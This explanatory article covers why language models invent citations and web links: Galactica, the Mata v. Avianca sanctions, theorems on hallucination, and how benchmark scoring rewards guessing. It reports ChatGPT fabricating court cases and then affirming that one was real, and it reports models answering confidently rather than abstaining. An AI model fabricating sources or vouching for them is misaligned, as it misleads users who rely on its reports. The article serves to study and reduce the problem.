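# Hallucinated links and references in large language models: causes, frequency and remedies

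## What are hallucinated links and references, and when did they become a known problem?

A hallucinated reference cites a paper, book, court case or article that does not exist, or gives details that match no real work. A hallucinated link is a web address that never existed. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce both. The references are usually in the correct form, with believable authors, a suitable journal and page numbers, so readers tend to discover the problem only when they look for the work. Lawyers have put such references into court filings, and scientists have published them in papers. The problem became widely known in the winter of 2022–23, but a small language model was already inventing web addresses in 2015.

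### How a model writes a reference

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. This process generates references in the same way as any other text, without looking them up in a catalogue. For example, the name of an academic field is likely after the words "Journal of", and a year is likely after an opening bracket in a bibliography.

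The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and feedback from people or other programs. The company that offers the assistant also writes a system prompt, standing instructions that precede the user's first message and may include rules about citing sources.

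In closed-book generation, a model answers from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. With retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model before or while it answers. A retrieved page usually comes with its title and address, which the model can copy. In closed-book generation, the model has to rebuild the title, authors and address token by token from whatever its weights retain.

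Many references also carry an identifier. A URL is a web address that gives the location of a page on a site, and the site's owner can move or delete that page. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for an article or dataset. It starts with "10.", and a central service forwards readers to wherever the publisher currently keeps the work. An ISBN is a 13-digit number for one edition of a book, and its last digit is a checksum of the first twelve. These formats are strict and easy to learn from examples, but it is often impossible to work out the characters inside them from a title. A correctly formatted identifier is therefore weak evidence that a work exists. For example, one in ten random 13-digit numbers passes the ISBN checksum.

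### Five ways a citation can fail

The most obvious kind of hallucinated reference cites a work that does not exist. GPTZero, a company that sells software to detect machine-written text, found an example in the bibliography of a research paper on impersonation in video calls. The entry credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments, and gives a volume, issue and page range in an engineering journal. No such article exists, and GPTZero lists the entry's DOI and web address as fake too.

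A reference can also name a real work and get the details wrong. ChatGPT once cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 decision of a US federal appeals court. The federal judge Castel (2023) established in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that the Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, and that the volume and page ChatGPT supplied belong to an unrelated dispute. The same ChatGPT text contained unsupported citations, which point to a real source that does not say what the writer cites it for. It cited *In re Rimstat*, with the correct name and volume, in a discussion of how bankruptcy pauses lawsuits, but the decision concerns penalties for misconduct by lawyers.

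A link can fail because it is hallucinated or because it is stale. A hallucinated link is an address that a model made up and that never existed. Karpathy (2015) printed one from a small model of his own in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, an address on a Yahoo site ending in a long string of digits. A stale link once worked but is now dead, like the address of a government report after the ministry has rebuilt its website. The two look the same to a reader who clicks. Both are non-resolving links, a term for any address that returns an error or cannot be reached.

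A hallucinated citation often has several faults. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Ansari, who examined 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, and found more than one wrong field in every citation. One of Ansari's categories is "identifier hijacking". GPTZero's list includes an example, a reference whose preprint number opens a different article, so a working link does not prove that a reference is real.

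Counts of hallucinated citations depend heavily on how researchers define them. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for software that verifies references, defines a citation as a record of five fields: title, authors, address or identifier, venue and year. A citation is hallucinated if no authoritative scholarly source matches all the essential fields, but untidy formatting does not count. On a strict reading, a person who copies the wrong year into a bibliography has produced a hallucinated citation even if no AI was involved, because the definition does not consider how the mistake arose.

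Two attempts to separate invention from distortion show how much this matters. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) took citations that a database search had failed to confirm and scored each by its resemblance to the closest real publication:

| Label | Similarity score | Share of unconfirmed citations |
|---|---|---|
| Probable real | 65–79 | 58.3% |
| Near miss, a corrupted real title | 50–64 | 31% |
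| Distant chimera, loosely based on real work | 30–49 | 4.7% |
| Fabrication | below 30 | 6.0% |

On these figures, models mostly garble real works. However, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that Ansari classed 66 of the 100 NeurIPS citations as total fabrications. The samples differ, since Ansari's citations had made it into conference papers, but the scoring method probably explains more of the gap. The largest group in the table is labelled as likely real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for confirmation. A high score also shows only that a similar title exists, and in a crowded field an invented title can score well without being based on any particular paper.

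These errors need different fixes. A program that looks up titles can correct a wrong year in a citation to a real work, but if the work never existed, someone must find another source or drop the claim. An unsupported citation passes every such lookup, and the error can be found only by comparing the source with the sentence that cites it.

### Testing whether a link ever existed

Nobody can observe directly that a page never existed, so researchers rely on a substitute. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used a program that first requests the address. If the server returns an error code in the 400s or 500s, or no connection is possible, the link is non-resolving. The program then queries the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages, for a copy from any date. If the archive holds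 one, the link is stale. If it holds none, Rao and colleagues count the link as hallucinated. In their notation:

hallucinated links = non-resolving links − stale links

They made an exception for error code 403, "forbidden", which many academic publishers send to automated visitors while showing the page to human readers. When Rao and colleagues checked such addresses with browser software, 99.7% were live.

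The Wayback Machine covers a large but uneven part of the web, so a real page that has disappeared and was never archived looks invented. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this gap but still call their rates conservative lower bounds, even though counting such pages as hallucinated inflates the rates. Other errors lower them, because some sites answer any request with a generic page, which makes an invented address appear to work. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one.

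Separating stale links from hallucinated ones helps diagnose why links fail. Rao and colleagues applied the test to outputs from a 2025 benchmark. About 65% of the non-resolving links from OpenAI's deep research agent, a product that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations, were stale. That suggests the agent had found real addresses in a search index that was partly out of date. Four other OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4.1, had no stale links, because none of their dead addresses had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had composed the addresses rather than taken them from search results, but they could not inspect the products to confirm it, and each model had only roughly 18 to 35 dead links. Fresher indexes would reduce stale links, while preventing hallucinated ones requires changing how the model produces addresses.

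### From a blog post to a courtroom

Karpathy's 2015 model was tiny by later standards. He trained it on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia's source text to predict one character at a time, and it learned to close its brackets and to format headings, citations and links. He remarked of the Yahoo address that "the model just hallucinated it". The word has remained in use, although computer scientists such as Mary Shaw object to it. Shaw argues that it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Some writers prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation".

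Seven years later, Meta built a model for which citing was a central task. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained it on a curated scientific collection that included 48 million papers, and placed special markers around every citation so that the model would learn to supply citations where a text called for them. Identifying papers by title gave more accurate predictions than using an alphanumeric code, but in smaller models titles were also more prone to hallucination.

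In closed-book tests, the largest Galactica model named the right paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts and for 36.6% of 1,869 passages from papers that the team had held back from training. The best of the three search systems that Taylor and colleagues tested reached 30.9% on the concepts and 8.2% on the passages. They took this as a sign that a model could one day replace search for finding literature. The accuracy scores don't distinguish between naming the wrong paper and naming one that doesn't exist, a difference that turned out to be important. A search system can only make the first mistake because it picks from an index, but a model that writes out titles can make both.

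Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, its AI model for science, in mid-November 2022, and users soon found fabricated references. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* described citations that credited real researchers with papers that do not exist, and links to non-existent pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that the output was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". The team took the demo down on 17 November, three days after announcing it, as *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported. Its statement thanked users for their feedback but gave no reason. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, attribute the withdrawal to the model's "strong hallucinatory tendencies" or its underwhelming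 performance. On Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page, the developers acknowledge that training on high-quality academic text does not prevent hallucination, especially for less-cited concepts.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and complaints about its references began before the end of the year. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* (2022) includes a forum post by a user who had asked for literature on the mathematical treatment of lists. ChatGPT also invented newspaper articles, according to InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"*. In one case, someone contacted a Guardian journalist about an article that the journalist could not remember writing, on a subject the journalist did cover. The paper searched and found no trace of it, because ChatGPT had made it up. An interviewee in Omnibus, the newspaper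 of Aarhus University, described such inventions as a qualified guess at "an article the author could have written".

The problem became notorious through a lawsuit in New York, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". It answered his first question with general remarks and no cases. When he asked for specific holdings, and then for more of them, "the chatbot complied by making them up", in Judge Castel's words.

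A colleague of Schwartz signed the brief without reading any of the cases, and the firm filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. When the court demanded copies, the firm submitted text that ChatGPT had generated. The best-known of these opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court, and its docket number belonged to another lawsuit. It began with a claim over a man's death, then switched to a different Varghese who had been denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for the full decision without finding it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes.

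In his ruling of 22 June 2023, Castel found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for legal research. He punished the lawyers for bad faith, because they had failed to check the cases and had stood by them after both the opposing side and the court questioned their existence. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion, enclosing a copy of that opinion.

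## Why does a model that predicts the next word invent references?

During pretraining, a model learns to predict how real text continues. Most of a reference follows patterns that a model can learn this way, but some details are arbitrary, such as an article's first page number. A model that has not memorised those details fills them in with likely ones, and the output does not show which details it filled in this way. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech have derived lower limits on how often a base model should make such errors. They argue that many errors survive post-training because of how developers score their models. However, their best-known theorem applies less well to references than to facts such as birthdays.

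### One reference, field by field

Suppose someone asks a model that has no search tool for a paper on noise and sleep in hospital wards. The model has processed many references, so it can easily reproduce the format of surnames, initials and a year in brackets. Surnames that often appear in sleep research are likely to come first. The title will probably contain "noise", "sleep" and "patients", as many real titles on the subject do, and the journal will be one that publishes such work. A model can write all this from general knowledge of the field, and the result will sometimes match a real paper.

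The numbers in a reference are harder to predict. An article's first page number depends on the length of the articles printed before it, not on its topic. A DOI is partly predictable. One from the journal Nature, for example, contains a code for the journal and digits for the year, followed by a five-digit article number that a model would have to memorise. Web addresses are often partly predictable too. A model can predict that a newspaper article's address contains a section name and a few words of the headline, but not the number at the end.

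In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model had to reconstruct the database records of 50 publications. It usually gave the right year, but where the record needed a full date, it usually put 1 January. It left the DOI blank for 38 publications, and the 12 DOIs it supplied were all wrong.

Errors in single fields add up. Take an invented example in which a model gets the title right with probability 0.95, the year and the journal with 0.9 each, the authors with 0.85, the volume and pages with 0.6 and the DOI with 0.3. If the errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct reference is:

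0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12

In this made-up example, fields are correct 75% of the time on average, but only 12% of references are entirely correct. Dropping the page numbers and the DOI would raise that to 65%. The ranking of fields by accuracy is realistic. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, earlier tests consistently found that titles were the most accurate field and DOIs the least accurate, with frequent errors in volumes and pages.

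In practice, though, errors cluster. The same paper reports a 2026 test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search switched on, in which 83.6% of fields were correct. With eight or nine fields to an entry, independent errors would have left fewer than a quarter of the entries fully correct, but 50.9% were. Sometimes a model substituted a different work, so the authors, title and venue were all wrong, and sometimes only one field was wrong. Multiplying the accuracies of the fields therefore underestimates the share of references that are fully correct, while the average field accuracy overestimates it.

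A model can learn even arbitrary details, such as a long author list, if they are repeated often enough in its training data. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) scored 100 references that a model had generated on twenty research topics: 15 were fully correct, 68 partly wrong and 17 wholly hallucinated. Yet the model could reproduce word for word the record of the paper that introduced the vision transformer, an influential design for image recognition, including all twelve authors.

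### Early words constrain later ones

Once the software has picked a token, the model cannot delete it. Suppose the software picks Chen, a common surname in the field, for a reference on noise in hospital wards. Every later probability then depends on that name. If no Chen has written on the subject, no title can complete the reference truthfully, but a believable title is still a far likelier continuation than an admission of error, because published bibliographies don't contain such admissions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, remark that a model is unlikely to continue with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training text contains no such retractions.

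Some researchers therefore blame hallucination on writing one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala disagree, on mathematical grounds. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

D(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Any distribution over complete references can be expressed as a series of next-token predictions, including one that contains only real references. A perfect model would begin a reference with a surname such as Chen only as often as real references on the subject do, and a real title would always be available to follow. Actual models sometimes write a surname that no real title can follow because they have learned the surnames in a field better than which papers exist. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that limits on computation may still make writing one token at a time a handicap in practice.

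They see a deeper problem in the difference between predicting text and stating facts. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone keyboard to make after "tuna". But if a model makes up a whole sentence like this, with a person, a place and a day, the sentence is almost certainly false. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting real text well, and a model can become very good at this without any check on what it would write by itself.

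### From judging references to writing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a theorem by comparing writing with an apparently easier task, judging whether a text is valid. Imagine a pile of texts. Half come from the training data, and the proof assumes that all of these are true. The other half are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible false texts. A language model can sort the pile by its own probabilities: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false texts. The theorem then relates the errors in sorting to the errors in writing:

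err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of plausible texts that are valid, so |V|/|E| is small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the probability those texts have in the training distribution.

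With hypothetical values of 0.10 for err_iiv, 0.01 for |V|/|E| and 0.02 for δ, at least 17% of what the model writes must be false.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the pile. When the model wrongly accepts a false reference, it gives that reference a probability above 1/|E|, but the reference makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model can also wrongly reject a real reference by giving it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected texts the same total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of probability, since the model gives none of them more than 1/|E|, and the rest falls on false texts.

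Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the accepted texts too much probability overall, lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would fit the training text better, and training should find that adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions agree with this. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. A small δ matters because a model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but has a large δ and is useless for predicting text. The theorem thus concerns base models and leaves open whether a finished assistant must invent references.

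Language models tend to make mistakes on facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns that a model can learn, and large models rarely get them wrong. The article number in a DOI is more like the birthday, because a model can't work it out from the patterns in other references.

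### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues model arbitrary facts as questions that each have one correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. "I don't know" also counts as a valid response. For these facts, the theorem gives a number that depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data.

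The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used things seen only once to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds in a wood, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, a high singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once in the training data) suggests that many facts of the same kind are missing from the data, and a model asked for one of those has not seen the answer.

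With probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, N is 100 million, δ is near 0, and there are enough wrong answers to make the second term negligible. The third term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18.5% of the time. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates each, the minimum is 18.0%. With only a million examples, the third term grows and the minimum drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate of about the singleton rate, so for large training sets the limit is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

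Kalai and Vempala proved the original version in 2023 for models that write without a prompt and cannot abstain. They called the singletons "monofacts". The 2025 theorem extends the result to models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know".

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, doubt that calibration is essential to explaining hallucination. They use a simpler quantity, innovation, which is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, true statements are rare among the plausible ones, and the training data don't show which unseen statements are true. Almost all the probability that a model gives to unseen statements therefore goes to false ones. A calibrated model has to innovate when many facts are missing from its training data, but a badly calibrated model can innovate too, so giving up calibration does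 not by itself prevent hallucination. Adding training data does not prevent it either if the model continues to innovate.

Applied to references, this would mean that a model is safe from hallucinating only if it repeats references from its training data. However, the framework simplifies real bibliographies by treating every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. An unfamiliar paper on sleep is more likely to exist if its supposed author is a sleep researcher than a medieval historian. The framework also includes no independent standard of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something that Wikipedia could not have contained.

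One experiment has tested the singleton claim directly. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. These models generate each item from only the one before it, so they easily combine the cast of one film with the director of another, much as a chatbot combines a real author with somebody else's article. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. With perfect calibration it should have risen to nearly 100%, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

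Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on synthetic biographies. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. They also tried repeating 5% of the training examples ten times, which makes a model overconfident about those examples and less likely to generate facts it has barely learned. This cut hallucinations by roughly 40% in the smallest T5 model. In GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots, the best reduction was 8–10%, and it appeared only when the repetition came early in training. Late repetition made hallucination worse. The experiments support the direction of the effect the theorem predicts, but they are weak evidence about its size in commercial models, which are vastly larger and learn most of their facts in pretraining. They were also not wholly independent, since the journal that published them,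 *PNAS*, lists Kalai and Vempala as the reviewers.

### Do references fit the theorem?

The question "What is this paper's DOI?" is close to the kind the singleton theorem assumes. It has one right answer and an enormous number of wrong ones, and the article number in the DOI follows no useful pattern. A request such as "Recommend five papers on noise in hospitals" has many correct answers, so the singleton theorem does not cover it. The general theorem about judging and writing still does, because Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood.

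Having many right answers should help, because a model can choose papers it has memorised well. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on computer science papers rose with a paper's citation count, and that its recall was almost word for word above roughly 1,000 citations. But of the 1.92 million English-language papers published up to 2019 that Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) collected for *Dreaming Up Authors*, only about 0.1% had more than 1,024 citations, and the median was 7. A model asked for papers on a narrow subject soon runs out of famous ones. Asking for five references also makes an error more likely. If each has a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time.

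Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, raised a more serious objection. Scholars want readers, so a paper's title usually appears in several places: on a personal web page, in a CV, in library indexes and in other papers' bibliographies. If so, references have a low singleton rate, and the theorem doesn't explain why models invent their titles. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the point and suggest another cause. A neural network may be a poor model for this kind of fact, less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. Its weights have to encode a great deal besides bibliographies. The general theorem allows for this, because a poor model is bad at telling valid statements from invalid ones even when the training data contain every answer.

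*Dreaming Up Authors* bears on both explanations. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked for the authors. The error rate was the share of all distinct names, real and generated, that appeared in only one of the two lists. If a paper has three authors and the model gives one of them plus one wrong name, three of the four names appear in only one list, so the error rate is 75%. Error rates exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones, with the same trend in every model and field. The prompt asked for names only, which discouraged the models from declining to answer, so these figures are a better guide to failed recall than to what a chatbot would say in conversation.

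Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Zhong and colleagues used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears there. To check this, they searched two open training collections for titles together with first authors. Papers with up to four citations, 44% of the full set, hardly appeared. That casts doubt on the idea that a typical paper is repeated across the web, although the search missed matches that differed in capitalisation or punctuation. Yet when the questions were multiple choice, the models often recognised authors they had failed to name. Zhong and colleagues conclude that in most failures the model contains the information but does not recall it. This favours the poor-model explanation, at least for author names. A DOI or page range probably appears in fewer places than a title, so the singleton theorem may matter more for those fields.

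### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Post-training could in principle teach a model to leave out any reference it is unsure of. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 60% chance of giving the right reference, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an unhelpful "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors might get 5 or 6.

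Accuracy alone can hide whether a model answers wrongly or declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt instructed both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test reflected how often it declined to answer.

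*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the main point but qualifies it. On a multiple-choice test, guessing raises the expected score even for a model that knows nothing. On open questions, it helps only if the model has some information about the answer. A five-digit article number picked at random is right once in 100,000 tries, so scoring is very unlikely to have rewarded that particular guess. It is more likely that the model learned on easier questions to always answer. The paper also distinguishes between the benchmarks used to choose between finished models and the rewards that shape a model during training. The review of ten benchmarks is good evidence about how finished models are chosen, but only indirect evidence about training rewards.

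Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9. The reference with a 60% chance of being right now scores

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3

on average, against 0 for abstaining. At exactly 90% confidence the two options are equal, and above that the model should answer. Some school exams have long used such penalties.

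To show how scoring affects the choice of remedy, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four models in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the average score per question, first with no penalty for errors and then with 1 point off for each error.

| Model | No penalty, without check | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
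|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that counted errors. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

Stating the penalty in the prompt made the models abstain more often, but they still overestimated their chances of being right and answered too often. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than declining every question.

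## Can a model tell that it is inventing a reference?

Penalties for wrong answers help only if something in the model distinguishes references it has learned from ones it is making up. Experiments since 2023 have found signals that separate most hallucinated references from real ones, both in a model's answers to follow-up questions and in its internal activity. However, some of these signals mainly reflect how familiar a name is, and models often write a hallucinated reference even when the signals are present.

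### Questioning a model about its own titles

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether a model could expose its own hallucinated references without a search engine or database. They used GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each model checked only its own output, in four steps:

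1. The model listed five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles.
2. The researchers asked the model ten times whether a given title existed, and recorded the share of answers containing "yes". They tried three wordings of this direct question.
3. They asked the model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the work.
4. The same model compared the resulting author lists in pairs and estimated how far they overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The average overlap was the title's score.

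Agrawal and colleagues searched Bing for each generated title in quotation marks and counted it as hallucinated if nothing came up. Four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were hallucinated, compared with 59.6% for ChatGPT, 73.6% for GPT-3 and between 66% and 77% for the Llama 2 models.

The standard measure of such a test is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen hallucinated title as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the question about authors scored 0.878 and the plainest direct question 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, the question about authors scored higher than all the direct questions. Averaging both kinds of question gave the best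 result for every model, but the checks worked poorly on GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models.

The question about authors works because a real title usually appears next to its authors' names in the training data. Those names are therefore very likely to follow the title, and separate sessions tend to repeat them. No names have ever followed a made-up title, so the probability is spread over many people in the field. If a model picks the first author from 20 equally likely researchers, the chance that three sessions all pick the same one is 1 in 400. A yes-or-no question leaves much less room for disagreement. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 because the title sounds plausible, three sessions all answer "yes" 51% of the time. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT this kind of question when he asked whether the *Varghese* case was real.

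The method fails when a made-up title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agreement shows only that the model strongly favours one answer. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that consistency checks miss any error about which a model is overconfident. The same problem limits a related test that looks for agreement between several models.

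The opposite mistake happens when the model produces a real title but cannot recall who wrote it. This could be common for obscure work, since Zhong and colleagues found that when papers were rarely cited, models almost always failed to name their authors.

Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and acknowledged that looking up titles in a publication index would be more accurate. They were more interested in why models invent references. If a model can detect that a title it generated is made up, its weights already hold some of the information needed to avoid the error, and a different way of generating text might use that information. The evidence for this is much stronger for GPT-4 than for the small models.

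### Familiar names switch off a refusal

Agrawal and colleagues could observe only what the models wrote. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke this activity down into features, which are patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces an output.

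In one test, the researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. No known athlete has that name, and Claude replied that it could find no record of him. When the researchers removed the conversation format, so that the model continued a sentence as a base model would, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

They traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features, which the conversation format activates by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

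The researchers then artificially strengthened the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words that suggested doubt, such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to expectations, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

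The same mechanism appeared in questions about academic papers. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. But it answered when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, naming "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the features that had suppressed the refusal for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Weakening them further strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made Claude decline. Strengthening them in the question about Batson made Claude hallucinate.

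Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper of his. It then supplied a plausible title from his field. This is direct evidence about how one hallucinated reference arose, but it comes from a few prompts to a single model.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features with a larger set of questions. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active for LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine". Both worked across all four categories.

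Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost all of them. Removing that feature's influence from the weights made refusals much rarer, while strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly. The larger Gemma 2 model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

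The features came from the base model but controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining had already produced a way of recognising names, and that post-training linked it to refusal. The unknown-name feature also interfered with recall. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it, the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about a name attended less to that name.

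### Probes for invented citations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether a title is real. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained probes on references that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had generated on 50 computer science topics. They used a separate probe for each field of a reference:

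| Field | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Authors | 0.935 |
| Title | 0.888 |
| DOI | about 0.88 |
| Year | 0.830 |
| Journal or conference | about 0.82 |

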